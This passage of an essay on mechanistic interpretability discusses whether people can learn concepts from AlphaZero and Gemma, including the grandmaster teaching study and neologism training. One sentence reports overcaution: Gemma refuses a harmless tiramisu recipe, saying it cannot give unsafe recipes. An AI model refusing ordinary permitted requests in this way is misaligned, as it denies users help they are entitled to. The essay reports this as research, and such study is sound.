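To solve this problem, Landau and Keren look to theories on which a state's content depends on its function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that a state can get its function from learning as well as from evolution, as long as the state helps the system succeed. On this view, researchers would need to know how later parts of a network use a state as well as what activates it. If a network used the state to predict barking, for instance, "dog" would be a better description than "dog, or horse in bad light".

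Such theories also imply that geometry alone doesn't determine content. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a man. On older versions of these theories, the copy's states would represent nothing, because they have no history. Shea holds that they could acquire content once the copy began to interact with its surroundings and learn from the results. If that is right, a network that got its weights by accident could have the same geometry as a trained network but, at first, none of its content.

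Calvo Garzon uses Quine to reach a similar conclusion. He imagines two networks that learn different translations of an unknown language. One learns sentences about white rabbits, and the other learns sentences about white "99% undetached rabbit parts". Parts this large are meant to avoid Evans's objection, because a brown rabbit with a white tail has no white part of that size. In both networks, "white" is related to the word for rabbits just as it is to the word for cats. He therefore expects both to match a network trained on the original language equally well.

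Churchland answered that the second network would also have to learn about percentages and parts, and that this would show up as extra detail in its geometry. Calvo Garzon replied that the first network would also need words for percentages and parts if it learned all of English. Neither of them had trained the networks, so both claims are predictions. But Quine's proxy functions support Calvo Garzon's reply without any training, since reinterpreting all of a network's states together leaves every distance between them the same.

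Churchland's appeal to causal connections would rule out the more extravagant reinterpretations, such as one on which a state activated by rabbits refers to the moon. He would also need something like Lewis's preference for natural properties to rule out the interpretation that the state refers to rabbit parts.

An inspector who only wants to reuse her labels on a new classifier can ignore Quine's problem, but she still has to check that the old labels are right. Suppose both classifiers group healthy shaggy ink caps with rotten mushrooms. Their geometries may then match perfectly, and if she has wrongly labelled the first classifier's feature "decay", she will repeat the mistake with the second.

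## Whether people can learn concepts they cannot translate

An inspector who can't find the right words for a feature may still be able to learn what it tracks, as Kuhn's historians learned "phlogiston" without translating it. Chess offers a real test of this, because AlphaZero plays better than any person and learned entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

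### Finding a new concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search that plays out possible continuations. From any position, the search arrives at a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the preference, and that the network stores this concept as a direction v in its activations. They looked for a direction that satisfies

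v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those on a worse line. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons. The preferred line gives the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 1), and a worse line gives (2, 4), (3, 0) and (3, 5). The direction (1, 0) passes, because the first number is higher on the preferred line at every step, while (0, 1) fails at the first step. A direction that passes may track something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

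Schut and colleagues searched for advanced concepts using positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting directions represented familiar concepts or fit only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. This version chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on the rest. Copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

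The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

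The novelty filter shows that human games seldom produce certain patterns in AlphaZero's network, but people may understand plans they seldom play. As Schut and colleagues point out, people play with limited time and energy, and often choose a safe move over the best one. A grandmaster might therefore avoid a slow, complicated plan that they know about.

### Four grandmasters

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju, who have all won world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best moves in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

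| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. But much of this could be luck, since the fourth player's entire gain was one extra puzzle. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last sets at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty. But each set had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder by chance.

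Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call the gain statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, but that error doesn't fit their counts. For any whole-number changes that match these results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error. Among the ten scores that changed, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The results favour learning, but much less strongly than the reported error suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

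### Understanding or imitation

The final puzzles showed new positions, so the players couldn't have succeeded by remembering AlphaZero's moves. But they could have improved by learning that AlphaZero's answers are often surprising, without grasping any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious moves.

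The test of the grandmasters could have included a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as the test of the student networks did. This control would be useful because a student network that trained on the positions for one concept also got better at random positions.

The players' comments are some evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, which puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, to provoke Black into moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This leaves Black's king weaker. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved to h6. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move to g5 "clever" because it provokes the pawn. This player had solved none of the four puzzles for that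 concept, and then solved two of the four new ones.

The scores may also understate what the players understood. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues noted that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. That version also describes a failure with a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. Before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in one of these puzzles and understood the general plan. Afterwards, in a new puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could answer with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's calculations, which continued past that reply, the rook was misplaced.

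Pairs of positions that differ in one relevant detail would make a better test. Researchers could show players the bishop puzzle's critical position with and without the pawn on h6, and ask each time whether White should sacrifice the queen. Someone who had only learned to expect surprising moves would sacrifice the queen in both positions.

Even a clear success on this test wouldn't show that the concept was untranslatable. The grandmasters explained individual moves in ordinary chess terms, but it is hard to state what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" for one concept, but they warn that such labels oversimplify. They add that any description will sound like existing ideas, because its words already have meanings, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. They taught only by example, so to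 find out whether words would have worked as well, they would need to give other grandmasters the best written account available and compare the results.

AlphaZero may also differ from people more in its priorities than in its concepts. When Schut and colleagues compared the bishop concept's direction with the directions for known ideas, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They suggest that human players rely on rules such as bringing the king to safety, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, AlphaZero has a different scheme in Aune's sense, one that combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way.

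### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. A language model first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that maps it to a list of numbers called an embedding. The later layers receive only these numbers, so researchers can add an invented word to the table and train its embedding while keeping every other weight fixed.

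Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with two possible responses, only one of which has the property the word should stand for. Without using a definition of the word, training adjusts its embedding to make the model more likely to give that response and less likely to give the other. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

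Hewitt and colleagues tried this with three words on Gemma, a language model from Google. One word replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. In their test, Gemma never met the length requirements with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

Another word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied, although the word had been trained on general instructions and not on this game.

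The remaining word was for Gemma's own standard of quality. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the word was trained on the difference between the best and the worst. Gemma later gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to the responses it wrote when asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones, even though the training had included no negated examples. Refusals were often among the responses Gemma scored lowest, and when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes.

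The words for length and variety teach Gemma human concepts. Only the word for quality can help teach people one of Gemma's concepts, and being able to type the word doesn't mean they understand it. Until they have studied the responses it produces, they are deferring to Gemma about what it means, as English speakers might defer to a data-mining system about "gloobish". The researchers learned something about Gemma's standard of quality from the refusal, but they could report it in plain English.

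In response to the objection that existing words are enough, Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description may always be possible, but compare relying on one to living without the word "house". Speakers would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that any concept needs a new word. Their point about bias is more useful to an inspector. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new label would have reminded everyone that the neuron probably differs from human judgements of sentiment. Similarly, the inspector of the mushroom classifier would be less likely to overlook the ink caps if she gave the "decayed" feature a new name.

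### A model's description of its own words

A model that has learned a new word may also be able to say what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained Gemma on new words for seven simple properties of a response. They then asked it for synonyms and asked it twelve open-ended questions, such as what responses of this kind are like. Another model combined the answers into one description. The researchers tested each description with what they call plug-in evaluation, which means putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether Gemma behaves the same way.

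A score of 0% means Gemma behaved as it normally does, and 100% means it showed the property as strongly as the training examples did.

| Property of the response | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
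| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, since Gemma's training examples had contained no descriptions of the words. But a description can score high without being a correct translation. The description of the word for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Doing so produces wrong answers even more reliably than the new word did, but the score doesn't distinguish a string of random characters from a confident false statement.

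A low score doesn't mean that a concept is untranslatable either, because a model may fail to describe something that people can easily put into words. Gemma learned to make "like" about 9% of its words, but the description drawn from its answers had much less effect. Anyone who read a few of the responses could have written "uses the word 'like' constantly".

Some of the synonyms worked on models but made no sense to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini, another Google model. This is a real case of the problem with "solemn", a label that might work between models but mislead people. But we can translate "lack" as "brief" once we have seen the responses.

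The researchers could already describe all seven properties. In a further experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine's own concept by training a word for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. When they used the word, 67% of Gemma's responses had the property, compared with 28% when they gave Gemma five examples in the prompt instead. People can define this property by mentioning Gemini, but they can't learn from the definition what such responses are like. Researchers could prompt Gemma to describe the word, then test whether people can use the description to pick out the right responses.

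### Explanatory optimism

These experiments teach people and models a few concepts at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether machines have any important concepts that people could never understand, which they call alien concepts. They argue that if a network depended heavily on alien concepts, researchers could not hope to explain it by its inner workings.

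They call the contrary view the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that people can understand most of it. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who developed it by analogy with computers in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Similarly, some minds might be universal explainers, able to understand whatever any other mind of their class understands.

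Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true, and they want others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They argue instead that interpretability research can succeed only if at least the weak form holds. This gives researchers a reason to hope that the weak form holds, but it isn't evidence that it does. The argument also overstates what researchers need, because an inspector who understood a tenth of a network's features could still use that knowledge.

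The claim depends largely on the complexity class, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define. If the class contains only intelligences that people can understand, the principle is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about a given network. If it contains every possible computer program, the analogy with computers doesn't support the principle, because a person with enough time and paper could imitate any network by doing its arithmetic without acquiring any of its concepts.

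The definition of an alien concept also conflates two ideas that Kuhn separates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as both effectively untranslatable into human terms and fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. If being untranslatable is enough to make a concept alien, then people can learn some alien concepts, such as the look that the forager learned, and finding one doesn't threaten optimism. But failing to describe a concept well doesn't show that it is alien if alien concepts have to be incomprehensible.

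The principle itself is about understanding, so the second reading fits it better. On that reading, strong optimism could be true of a network full of untranslatable concepts.

### Limits of memory and time

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people have limited memory, speed and attention. Strong optimism allows for these limits by assuming people have enough time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools. Such help is often enough. For example, most people can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but they can on paper, and they can understand why the method works because one short explanation covers all the steps.

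A concept without a short explanation is a harder case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. We understand a set of observations by finding a regularity that lets us describe them more briefly, so if the observations are purely random, there is nothing to understand. They add that networks succeed on new data by picking up regularities in the world, which seems to imply that whatever lets a network succeed can be compressed. But an explanation can be shorter than the data and still be too long for a person to follow. For example, a rule with a million conditions might summarise a billion photographs.

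Learning by example also takes time. A mycologist who studied one photograph a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to see ten million photographs. A concept that required that many examples might be learnable in principle, but no mycologist would ever learn it. Better teaching could reduce the number of examples needed, as it did for AlphaZero's students. After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen positions, they had learned the concept to a level that took AlphaZero at least 10,000 more rounds of ordinary training.

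Nagel's adult with a mental age of nine will never grasp some mathematics, however long the lessons last. A strong optimist has to hold that other adults have passed a threshold beyond which they can learn anything important. The chess study doesn't support a claim that broad, because it tested only 13 concepts, already filtered for teachability, on people in the top 0.004% of ranked players. A concept that only the world's best players can learn is "human-understandable" in one sense, but everyone else still has to trust what those players say about it.

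The weak form avoids some of these problems, but "most" can leave out what an inspector needs. Suppose she understands the features behind 99% of the mushroom classifier's answers. If the other 1% includes all the cases where it calls a poisonous mushroom edible, her understanding meets the standard of weak optimism but covers none of these dangerous errors.

### Tools that carry human theory

Learners also depend on the tools that select their examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation of a network is theory-laden, meaning it depends partly on the researchers' prior assumptions. Kuhn and others had said the same of scientific observation.

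Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, which relies on human theory even though it needs no labels. Anyone who uses one assumes that the network stores features as directions and that only a few are active at a time. Some designs keep only the strongest activations, and so assume that a weakly active feature rarely matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can separate the factors behind a set of data without some assumption about its structure.

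The search for AlphaZero's concepts also relied on assumptions about what a concept is. Schut and colleagues chose a method without labels to reduce human bias, but they assumed that each concept was a single direction and that one concept explained each plan. They acknowledge that they could have missed a concept that AlphaZero stored around a circle, as language models store the days of the week. Even if a search like this finds a strange concept, it can't establish that there are no others.

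However, these assumptions are about how the network encodes concepts, not what the concepts are. Human categories enter when someone names the feature, or when researchers keep only the concepts they can teach. Evidence can also correct the assumptions. Researchers first looked for black and white discs in the Othello network, then switched to "mine" and "yours" after later tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation depends on what people want to do with it. An inspector who has to guarantee that a network is safe needs a more precise account than someone who only wants to steer its behaviour roughly. How well someone needs to learn a concept also depends on what they want to do with it. If the forager sorts 95% of photographs as the classifier does, she may know the look well enough to teach it to a friend, but she may not be able to predict how the classifier will treat the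 next unusual mushroom.
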